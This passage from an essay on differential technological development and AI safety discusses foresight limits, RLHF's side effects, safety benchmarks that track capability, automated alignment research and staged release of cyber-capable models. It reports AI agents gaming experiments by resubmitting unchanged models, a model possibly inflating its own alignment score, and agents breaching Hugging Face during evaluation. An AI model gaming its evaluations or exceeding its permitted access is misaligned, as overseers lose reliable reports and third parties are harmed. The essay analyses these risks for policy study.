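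The economists have become more guarded. In an early draft he wrote alone, Aschenbrenner warned that people may be unable to avert catastrophe if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research yields less and less. In the December 2025 version of their joint paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that some positive rate of technological growth minimises the risk and that this rate "may easily be high", so growth could also be too fast. Their work gives good reason to doubt that stopping growth is safe, but it cannot establish whether frontier AI is already advancing faster than the safest rate.

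### How much anyone can foresee

To improve the order in which technologies arrive, people need some idea of what those technologies will do. The British scholar David Collingridge described why this is difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could easily change its course, but they don't know enough about its effects to see why they should. By the time the effects are obvious, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing course has become slow and expensive. Collingridge used the example of the motor car. A British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the car's worst problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

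Cremer and Kemp apply the same doubt to differential technological development. They ask how scholars could reliably tell, years or decades in advance, which future technologies will be riskier.

Some effects of a technology can be predicted from physics and engineering. Bostrom's 2009 paper recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler called theoretical applied science, which uses simulations and established laws to work out the properties of systems that nobody can build yet. This can reveal that a cheaper way to enrich uranium would also make nuclear weapons easier to build. The astronomer Ćirković goes further in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposing a map of possible technologies, or "tech tree", to locate the dangerous ones beforehand. Such a map would be less useful for AI. It could show that a capability is possible, but not when it will arrive or how people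 will use it, because those depend on companies, armies and laws. Bostrom agrees that the uses of a capability are often harder to foresee than its eventual arrival.

Others, including Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, would give up prediction and rely on resilient institutions that learn quickly. Discussing their paper, Bostrom replies that learning from experience is itself a kind of prediction, since it assumes the future will resemble the past in some respects. He treats predictability as a matter of degree, which seems right.

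The forecasts may not need to be very good. In the illustrative model, suppose a funder can bring one of two technologies forward by a year but is unsure which is protective. Choosing correctly lowers the risk from 9.5% to 4.9%, while speeding up the dangerous technology by mistake raises it to 13.9%. The possible gain is slightly larger than the possible loss, so being right more than half the time would reduce the expected risk, before counting the cost of the project. In practice, many projects speed up both technologies at once, and a forecaster with a favourite project may be right less than half the time.

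Collingridge himself advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse if they turn out badly. For AI, this favours trying a model with a few users first, since a developer can end their access but cannot recall published weights. It also favours protections that are useful under many forecasts, such as better hospital ventilation, which would be worth having whether the next epidemic comes from a laboratory or a market.

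### Who can change the timing

The best theoretical support for the last premise comes from the study of directed technical change, which asks why inventors work on one kind of technology and not another. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous modelled an economy with a clean and a dirty way of producing similar goods. Scientists go where they expect the larger profit. If they are equally likely to succeed in either field, a simplified version of the model gives

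profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research ≈ (A_clean ÷ A_dirty)^k

where each A is the current productivity of that technology, and k is greater than zero when customers readily switch between the two. Take k = 1. If the dirty technology is twice as productive, clean research earns half as much, so scientists improve the dirty technology and its lead grows.

A subsidy can reverse this. Once clean technology has overtaken dirty technology, profit attracts scientists to it and the government can withdraw the subsidy. A temporary intervention can therefore change the direction of research permanently, provided the two technologies are close enough substitutes. Acemoglu and his co-authors recommend a carbon tax as well as research subsidies, and they find that delay is costly because it widens the gap between the two technologies.

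Solar power is again the best real example. Governments helped make it cheap by supporting it early, and the price of modules fell by more than 99% between the mid-1970s and 2019. From 2000, Germany guaranteed owners of solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years, which gave manufacturers, including many Chinese ones in later years, a reason to build large factories. A few governments thus helped cheap solar power arrive sooner for the whole world without needing a worldwide agreement.

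Cremer and Kemp doubt that this kind of steering would be easier or work better than a simple moratorium. They think that speeding up some technologies and slowing others across the world would require finely tuned regulation, because technologies are interlinked. Their objection is strong against slowing technologies down, because a rule that delays a dangerous technology faces the same evasion and the same rivals as a temporary ban, and arguably is one. It is much weaker against speeding technologies up, since a single foundation can pay for a vaccine even if every other funder refuses.

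A technology can also occasionally be slowed without everyone's consent. Nielsen mentions that since 2018 the United States has pressed ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, to restrict its sales to China. People in the industry told him that ASML's advantage is surprisingly hard to replicate, though he heard different explanations of why. He thinks replicating it might take well over a decade. Such opportunities depend on a monopoly that another country has a strong incentive to break. Sandbrink et al. conclude that foresight and control over timing are both "sometimes viable", which fairly describes the evidence.

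The solar example may apply only partly to AI. In Acemoglu et al.'s model, temporary subsidies work because clean energy replaces dirty energy. If the two were complements, using more clean energy would mean using more dirty energy too, and only an end to economic growth would prevent disaster. Much AI safety research is closer to a complement, because a method that makes a powerful model more reliable also makes it easier to sell and may encourage a company to build a stronger one. Funding for AI safety can therefore speed up the arrival of both the protection and the danger.

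## Telling protective AI research from dangerous AI research

Funders who want to speed up protective AI research without speeding up dangerous research need a way to tell the two apart. Bostrom's 2002 case for hastening superintelligence shows how much can depend on the order in which technologies arrive. He expected superintelligence to reduce the dangers of nanotechnology, but thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

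Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose nanotechnology carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 20% risk, and that a superintelligence which turns out well removes the risk from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the total is 28%.

This assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Bostrom took the danger seriously, and in the same paper he imagined a system that turns the solar system into a calculator to solve a mathematical problem. But researchers are now working to reduce that danger, so it may depend on how much time they have. If a delay let them cut the risk from 20% to 10%, putting nanotechnology first would give a total risk of 19% and become the safer order.

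The hope that AI can help with other dangers is as reasonable as it was in 2002. AI companies often argue that they must build better systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen accepts this for aligning a particular system, but he thinks this work will also lead to much more capable systems that nobody has aligned.

### A safety method that made chatbots useful

The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From many such choices, a second network learns to give each answer a score r, so that

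P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores two points more than answer B, raters should prefer A about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to give high-scoring answers, so developers can train it to be tactful, for example, without defining tact in code.

Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, partly as a first step towards safer AI. His *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defends that work. He expected the simplest workable approach to alignment would have people, perhaps helped by AI, judge a model's actions. He knew people can misjudge consequences and that a model might behave well until it was too late to correct it. But he thought researchers would make little progress on those problems until the basic method worked.

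OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. A critic who replied to Christiano's post thought that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft, and that feedback training was mostly responsible. Christiano attributed more of ChatGPT's effect to its free, simple chat interface and to how few people had noticed how good the models already were. After learning that the critic put total AI investment at $200 to $500 billion, he accepted $10 billion as plausible. He guessed that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic replied that the $10 billion was perhaps three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards general AI.

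The evidence in their exchange does not show how much the method contributed. OpenAI had two similar models, but only the newer one was trained with full reinforcement learning, and Christiano had seen comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. Other commenters noted that the newer model might also have had different training data. The critic cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot as an example of what happens without the method, but was relying on someone else's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

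Another objection is that if others would have developed feedback training anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if not, they are to blame for the acceleration. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or differently, still matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right, but if a project brings protection and danger forward by the same amount, the period of exposure stays the same length, so the gain has to come from later safety work that the early start made possible. Christiano conceded that most follow-up work hadn't gone that well with GPT-3, which he found the most compelling argument against the method's impact. The head start therefore probably helped less than he had hoped, although he also estimated that the harm was small.

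### Interpretability and evaluations

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. It might one day reveal that a model is lying, but it can also help engineers build better models. In 2022, Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it. Later that year, researchers designing H3, a new kind of language model, used a task based on induction heads to identify where alternatives to the standard design fell short.

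Evaluations measure what a model can do or tends to do. A set of hacking tasks can show a developer that a model is dangerous, but another developer could use the same tasks to train a better hacker. Running the test can also be hazardous, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were being evaluated at the time. Publishing the results while restricting access to the tasks avoids some of these risks but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

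### What safety benchmarks measure

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) showed why a funder cannot reliably avoid these arguments by paying for whatever improves scores on safety benchmarks. The title means presenting improvements in capability as advances in safety.

They first combined the results of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score for each model. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model.

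| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
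| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. GPQA is relevant to safety because its makers intended it partly for experiments in how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability.

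How a benchmark is scored can matter as much as its subject. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A more accurate model can therefore get a better Brier score without being better calibrated. Across the language models tested, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

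The study compares models, so it cannot show what any particular safety method does. A high correlation may also be good news, because the problem will probably shrink as models improve. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to focus on problems that scaling will not solve. They go too far when they conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research. Their data show that some popular benchmarks measure safety poorly, but researchers can use theory to identify a real danger before anyone knows how to measure it.

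Later studies have had mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily AI agents turn to dangerous behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) re-ran R-Judge, a benchmark that asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Models' average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records they correctly called safe had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models on the benchmark's main metric.

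The choice of models matters too. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety with seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but not with 18 (0.02). They describe their analysis as exploratory, but it is a good reason to distrust strong claims based on a handful of models.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test for social bias, was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues warned in 2024 that part of BBQ tracked capability, yet Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models.

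### Three tests for a research project

In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed judging safety research by how much it improves safety relative to general capability. Suppose two methods each halve the number of successful jailbreaks, but one also makes the model much better at programming. By this standard, the method that doesn't is preferable, because it provides the same protection with less added capability. This test is better than asking whether a project is "about safety", but it needs a broad measure of capability. Feedback training might barely change a model's exam results and still turn a text predictor into a product that millions of people want. An assessor who looked only at exam results would miss that effect, which is what worried Christiano's critics.

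Another test is whether companies would pay for the work anyway. Nielsen observes that markets supply safety well when customers bear an obvious and immediate risk. After several crashes of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. A chatbot that invents legal cases annoys the people who pay for it, so its maker has a reason to fix the problem. Customers have much less reason to pay for research that stops a model from helping someone attack a stranger. A charity will usually achieve more by funding that research, although work that companies would eventually do can still be worth funding if it is urgent.

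A funder can also ask whether a result is useful only to careful developers. A company that doesn't worry about sabotage has little use for a method that catches AI agents sabotaging its code, but any company would want a cheaper way to train reliable agents, which may help a reckless company move faster. However, a method that only careful developers adopt doesn't reduce the danger from other developers. If the main danger comes from the most careless company, it may be better to fund a method cheap and convenient enough that even that company will use it, and accept some acceleration.

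The tests can therefore give conflicting results, and a funder has to decide which failure is most worrying. They are still more informative than a project's label, because applying each one means working out what would change if the work succeeded.

### Using AI for protective work

Bostrom wanted to hasten superintelligence as a whole. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt for the research organisation Forethought, makes the narrower recommendation of speeding up AI tools that improve people's judgement, help them coordinate, or reduce a specific risk. They argue that when AI is advancing quickly, getting such a tool a few months earlier could matter a great deal. This is easier to defend than hastening superintelligence, because people can ask what a particular tool, such as one for forecasting, will do and who will use it. But most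 such tools run on general-purpose models, so the people who build them may come to want stronger models too.

Safety research is itself one of the jobs that AI might do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. For each problem, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents shared their results for up to 48 hours. On each benchmark, the experimenters measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

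share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 would close half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero overall.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems. The improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The experimenters also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, covering seven of the problems. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents had an advantage in this comparison, because the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while each automated winner was the best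 of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' low cost may matter more than these wins. Running the model cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used for the experiments, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, it raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, Sonnet 5 chose its data by running the same kind of audit that produced the score, which may have inflated the result.

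Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model significantly less capable, but not methods that made it more capable. Their experiment therefore shows that agents can improve safety scores cheaply, but not that the work passes Hendrycks and Mazeika's test. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. But Opus 4.8 also did the final check for cheating, and it might overlook the kinds of mistake it makes itself.

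The larger limitation is that all ten problems already had benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks that are hard to supervise. Even if the AIs doing this research are not trying to deceive anyone, their work may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then be wrongly confident that its next model was safe. Having plenty of convincing but mistaken research could be worse than having too little research, because it might persuade a company to go ahead with an unsafe model.

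### Whether automation favours safety

Agents that can do safety research can also work on making models more capable. Chen and colleagues worry that safety may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Some serious failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers cannot run hundreds of experiments that long in a weekend.

Automation can help even if it speeds up protective research less than capability research. In the earlier illustrative model, the danger was three years away and the protection five, leaving an exposed period of two years. If automation triples the pace of capability research, the danger arrives after one year. If protective research also triples its pace, the exposed period falls to eight months. If protective research speeds up by only a quarter, protection takes four years and the exposed period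 grows to three. The exposed period shrinks only if protective research becomes more than about 1.7 times as fast. But if the danger is a one-off event when someone switches on an uncontrollable system, protection has to be ready within the year, and protective research would need to go five times as fast.

Chen and colleagues measured only the safety side, so we cannot tell from their study which of these cases is closest to reality. The outcome will also depend on how developers divide the work. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that safety accounted for about 2% of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022. That figure is old, and article counts are a poor guide to spending or to unpublished work inside companies.

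Promises about compute are also hard to interpret. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team responsible. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, a fifth of its 2023 compute would be only 2% of a supply ten times as large. Automation makes the balance of research easier to change, since a company can move an AI system from capability work to safety work by giving it new instructions. But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether companies are doing this unless the companies publish how much compute each kind of research receives.

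## Giving defenders new capabilities before attackers

Some AI tools, such as programs that find flaws in software, are dual-use no matter how carefully funders choose their projects. But a developer can give vetted defenders access to such a tool before other people, which is called differential access. The value of this head start depends on how much defenders can do before attackers catch up.

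### How the balance can change with scale

The offence-defence balance is how much attackers gain from a technology compared with defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that it also depends on how much both sides invest. A wall along half a border gives little protection, because an invader can go round it. Doubling the spending can extend the wall along the whole border and far more than double the protection.

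Their main example from computing is the zero-day, a flaw that an attacker has found and the defenders have not. Suppose a program contains N flaws. Attackers put effort A into searching and defenders put in effort D, each unit of effort finds one flaw on average, and the two sides search independently. The expected number of zero-days is

E = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

The first part is the number of flaws the attackers find, and the rest is the share that the defenders miss. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

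| Effort by each side | Flaws attackers find | Share defenders miss | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search more for software flaws, attackers benefit until each side finds half the flaws, and defenders benefit after that. A better search tool has the same effect as more effort by both sides, so it may make software less safe for a while and then much safer. Defenders do better if AI tools tend to find the same flaws no matter who runs them.

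Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever defenders can block an attack at any point they fully cover and can eventually gather the resources to cover every point, but until then leave gaps that attackers can use. They doubt that missile defence meets these conditions, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in each other's way if a ship fired enough of them to close every path. In their simple model, doubling the missiles on both sides doubles the expected number of hits.

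### Unpatched systems and pathogens

In the model of software flaws, a flaw becomes harmless once a defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a patch and users have to install it, while programmers keep adding new flaws. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models discovery and patching separately. In its baseline case, defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and patch them at 0.20. Both rates exceed the attackers' net growth rate of 0.15, and the expected total is 34 exploits. If both sides' capabilities double, the attackers' net rate rises to 0.55 but the discovery rate rises only to 0.50, and the expected total grows without limit. This result depends on the chosen rates, but it shows that equal progress can change the balance between attackers and defenders.

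Some organisations may never reach the stage at which defenders gain. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that security spending by companies such as Apple and Google also protects their customers, but that many of these customers run so much in-house software and unusual equipment that they need their own security investment. In 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an outdated Medicare portal, which shows how long an old system can stay online with an ordinary vulnerability.

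Defenders have the advantage of numbers. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn notes that when one defender recognises an attack, software can automatically warn the others. Defenders can also read attackers' forums and study their tools.

Numbers help much less against a pathogen that spreads from person to person, a case Garfinkel and Dafoe leave to future work. An attacker who releases one needs to succeed only once. If defences stop 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is

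1 − 0.99^n

If defenders have a 99% chance of stopping each independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. If AI enabled ten times as many people to try, raising the number of attempts from ten to a hundred, defenders would need a 99.9% chance of stopping each one to keep the risk at about 10%.

### The adaptation buffer

The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears and when it spreads widely. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she explains that the buffer is limited because matching any fixed level of ability soon gets much cheaper, even though training the best model costs more every year. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.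 Chip export controls might therefore limit who trains frontier AI, but they cannot keep a particular hacking ability from small groups for long.

If protection takes longer than the buffer lasts, the difference is the exposed period. Toner suggests that developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for some months, and that better forecasts of dangerous capabilities can lengthen it by letting people begin preparing earlier. Much of the preparation, such as training power company staff or planning how to recover from a large attack, needs no AI.

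She admits that this could fail if several threats arrive together, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She is also less hopeful that adaptation would work against an AI system that is out of control. Restricting customers' access does not stop an agent that misbehaves inside the developer's laboratory, as an OpenAI agent did in the Hugging Face breach.

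### Claude Mythos Preview

The first large trial of differential access for frontier AI was in cybersecurity. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld the model from the public and gave it to a group of organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, under the name Project Glasswing. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing such dangers, urged people to prepare for a world where these capabilities are widely available in "6, 12, 24 months", according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*.

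Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

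These organisations could repair their own code, but open-source software, which companies everywhere build into their products, often depends on a few volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with the model, which flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 90.6% were real and that 62.4% were as severe as the model had estimated. Of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, only 75 had patches. Some maintainers asked the company to report more slowly because they had no time to write more patches.

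The backlog has grown since. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the company's count for 22 May as 1,596 flaws of all severities disclosed and 97 patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew that 629 of those flaws had been patched. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but between those dates Anthropic disclosed about 21 flaws a day while the number of known patches rose by about three a day.

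These counts are rough because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and because many of its reports duplicated one another, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) acknowledges. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. It counts 37,966 findings, only 217 of them marked "fixed", and notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws reported by Anthropic that are listed in the main public catalogue. Defenders may have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or few of the flaws may have been of much use to attackers.

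The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). The company has a good reason for some of the secrecy, since describing a flaw before users have the patch helps attackers. But the secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging how well the restricted release has worked.

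Anthropic's restraint also applied only to its own model. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, came close to Mythos Preview on most tests of writing exploits.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (10 August 2026) describes two levels of access, based on the kind of work a defender does. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models without some of the filters that block legitimate security work. Daybreak Red adds models specially trained for tasks such as writing exploits. Applicants must verify their identity, accept monitoring and limits on use, and sign legal statements about their work.

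The levels differ sharply in what they permit. On OpenAI's own set of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with the ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. One sample request was for a tool that bypasses the password store on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies. Both a professional tester and a thief might need such a tool, so the arrangement's safety depends almost entirely on the vetting.

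OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An attacker could have combined them to break through one of the browser's defences. Google has fixed one, a high-severity flaw. The researchers also found over 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system, and in August they were still working with others to get those fixed.

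OpenAI then applied staged access to a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With suitable tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A small group of testers would get its advanced cyber functions first, then Daybreak Blue members. OpenAI trained the model to refuse forbidden cyber work for everyone else. In a test of attempts to trick it into such work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters may catch some of the rest, but a determined attacker can try many times.

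### Comparing the open-weight lag with the time it takes to patch

Restricted access works only until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier AI, estimated in July 2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

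In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. AISI also used a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November, at an estimated $46 a run compared with about $85 for Opus 4.5.

Suppose defenders receive a capability on day 0, find a flaw on day 30, and take another 30 days to check and report it. Maintainers then need two weeks to fix it, Anthropic's average for high and critical flaws, and users have 45 days to install the patch, roughly the usual wait before researchers publish details. Users are safe by day 119, just before a four-month lag ends. If defenders find the flaw on day 90 instead, users are safe only by day 179, which is two months too late if the lag is four months but in time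 if it is seven.

The two-week average probably makes this too optimistic, because it includes only flaws that have been patched. When Anthropic updated its count on 2 November, almost seven months after announcing Mythos Preview, 88% of the open-source flaws it had disclosed still had no known patch. Many of those reports were recent, but even the longer lag was too short for this software to be patched.

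The lag is also an average on tests and does not predict when attackers will gain a particular capability. The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack. AISI warns that its result does not show whether open-weight models will soon match the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But attackers who steal a closed model or trick it into helping them do not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up.

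### Resilience or restriction

If patching is the bottleneck, it may be better to spend effort on that than on controlling who uses a model. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), where they argued for improving society's resilience, meaning its ability to withstand and recover from misuse. Keeping capable models from spreading gets harder as training gets cheaper, concentrates power in a few companies, and leaves society with weak defences when the restriction fails. A model asked to write a persuasive email also often cannot distinguish marketing from fraud, whereas a mail filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead.

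The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* compares AI with nuclear weapons. Controlling the spread of nuclear weapons took inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was enforceable to some degree because the weapons need enriched uranium, whereas a model file can be copied without any such material.

This is a strong argument against relying on restriction for years. It is weaker against a delay of a few months, which is useful if defenders spend it making repairs. Such a delay gave Mozilla and others time to repair their software. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) treats adaptation as a complement to controls on how AI spreads, and the events of 2026 mostly support that view.

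Resilience is harder to achieve in biology than in software, because vaccines can't be distributed as quickly as software patches. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the first large vaccination campaigns in Western countries began eleven months later. Many poorer countries waited much longer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now beat PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, and it estimates that the general capabilities of open models trail those of closed models by four to eight months. If dangerous biological skills spread to open models that quickly, a new vaccine would probably come too late.

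Some biological defences can be prepared in advance. Toner, who says she is no expert in the field, suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and drugs that work against many viruses. She also suggests that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening would work whichever AI model a customer had used, so it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, but it also restricts access. There is a good case for restricting the most dangerous biological capabilities for longer, because defences take years to build and a single failure could kill a great many people.

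### Who chooses the defenders

At present the companies choose who gets access. All of Anthropic's named launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, though it later added 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Cyber Magazine (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the US government was among the first testers of Astra's full cyber functions and that OpenAI declined to name the other organisations. OpenAI sees sales to defenders as an important source of revenue, so it has a reason to favour customers who can pay. It has tried to offset this with $1 billion of subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks, volunteer maintainers and others. Even so, a company is still deciding who deserves protection, which is close to what Buterin wanted to avoid.

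Countries without access still benefit when a partner repairs software that everyone uses. A hospital in Kenya gets the same Firefox update as one in California. But attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what the patch fixed, so a hospital that installs updates slowly may be in more danger once the patch is out. Countries without access also have nobody scanning the software their own governments wrote.

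China also has no way to check whether the US government is using Astra to repair software or to spy. Chinese officials would be prudent to assume both and to want an equally capable model. Smaller states that fear being cut off have a reason to prefer open-weight models, which no foreign company can withdraw. Excluding these states may therefore increase demand for the models that shorten the buffer.

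## Why competing developers cut back on safety

A government that fears a rival's AI has a reason to build its own quickly, and companies competing for customers are under similar pressure. Safety testing and faster development often need the same staff, chips and time, so a developer may cut back on testing even if it would prefer that everyone tested more. Competition becomes a race when being first is worth so much that developers are tempted to give up safety for speed. Whether they do depends partly on how bad it would be to lose.

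### One choice, three different games

Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to be careful or fast. The risk of a disaster that ruins both is 10% if both are careful, 30% if one is fast and 40% if both are. A lone fast developer wins 90% of the time, and otherwise the odds are even. Winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe win by the rival is worth v. Each developer's expected payoff is then

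(1 − risk of disaster) × (chance of winning + chance of losing × v)

The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on v.

| Value of a rival's safe win (v) | Both careful | Fast against a careful rival | Careful against a fast rival | Both fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.675 | 0.665 | 0.385 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.686 | 0.574 | 0.54 |

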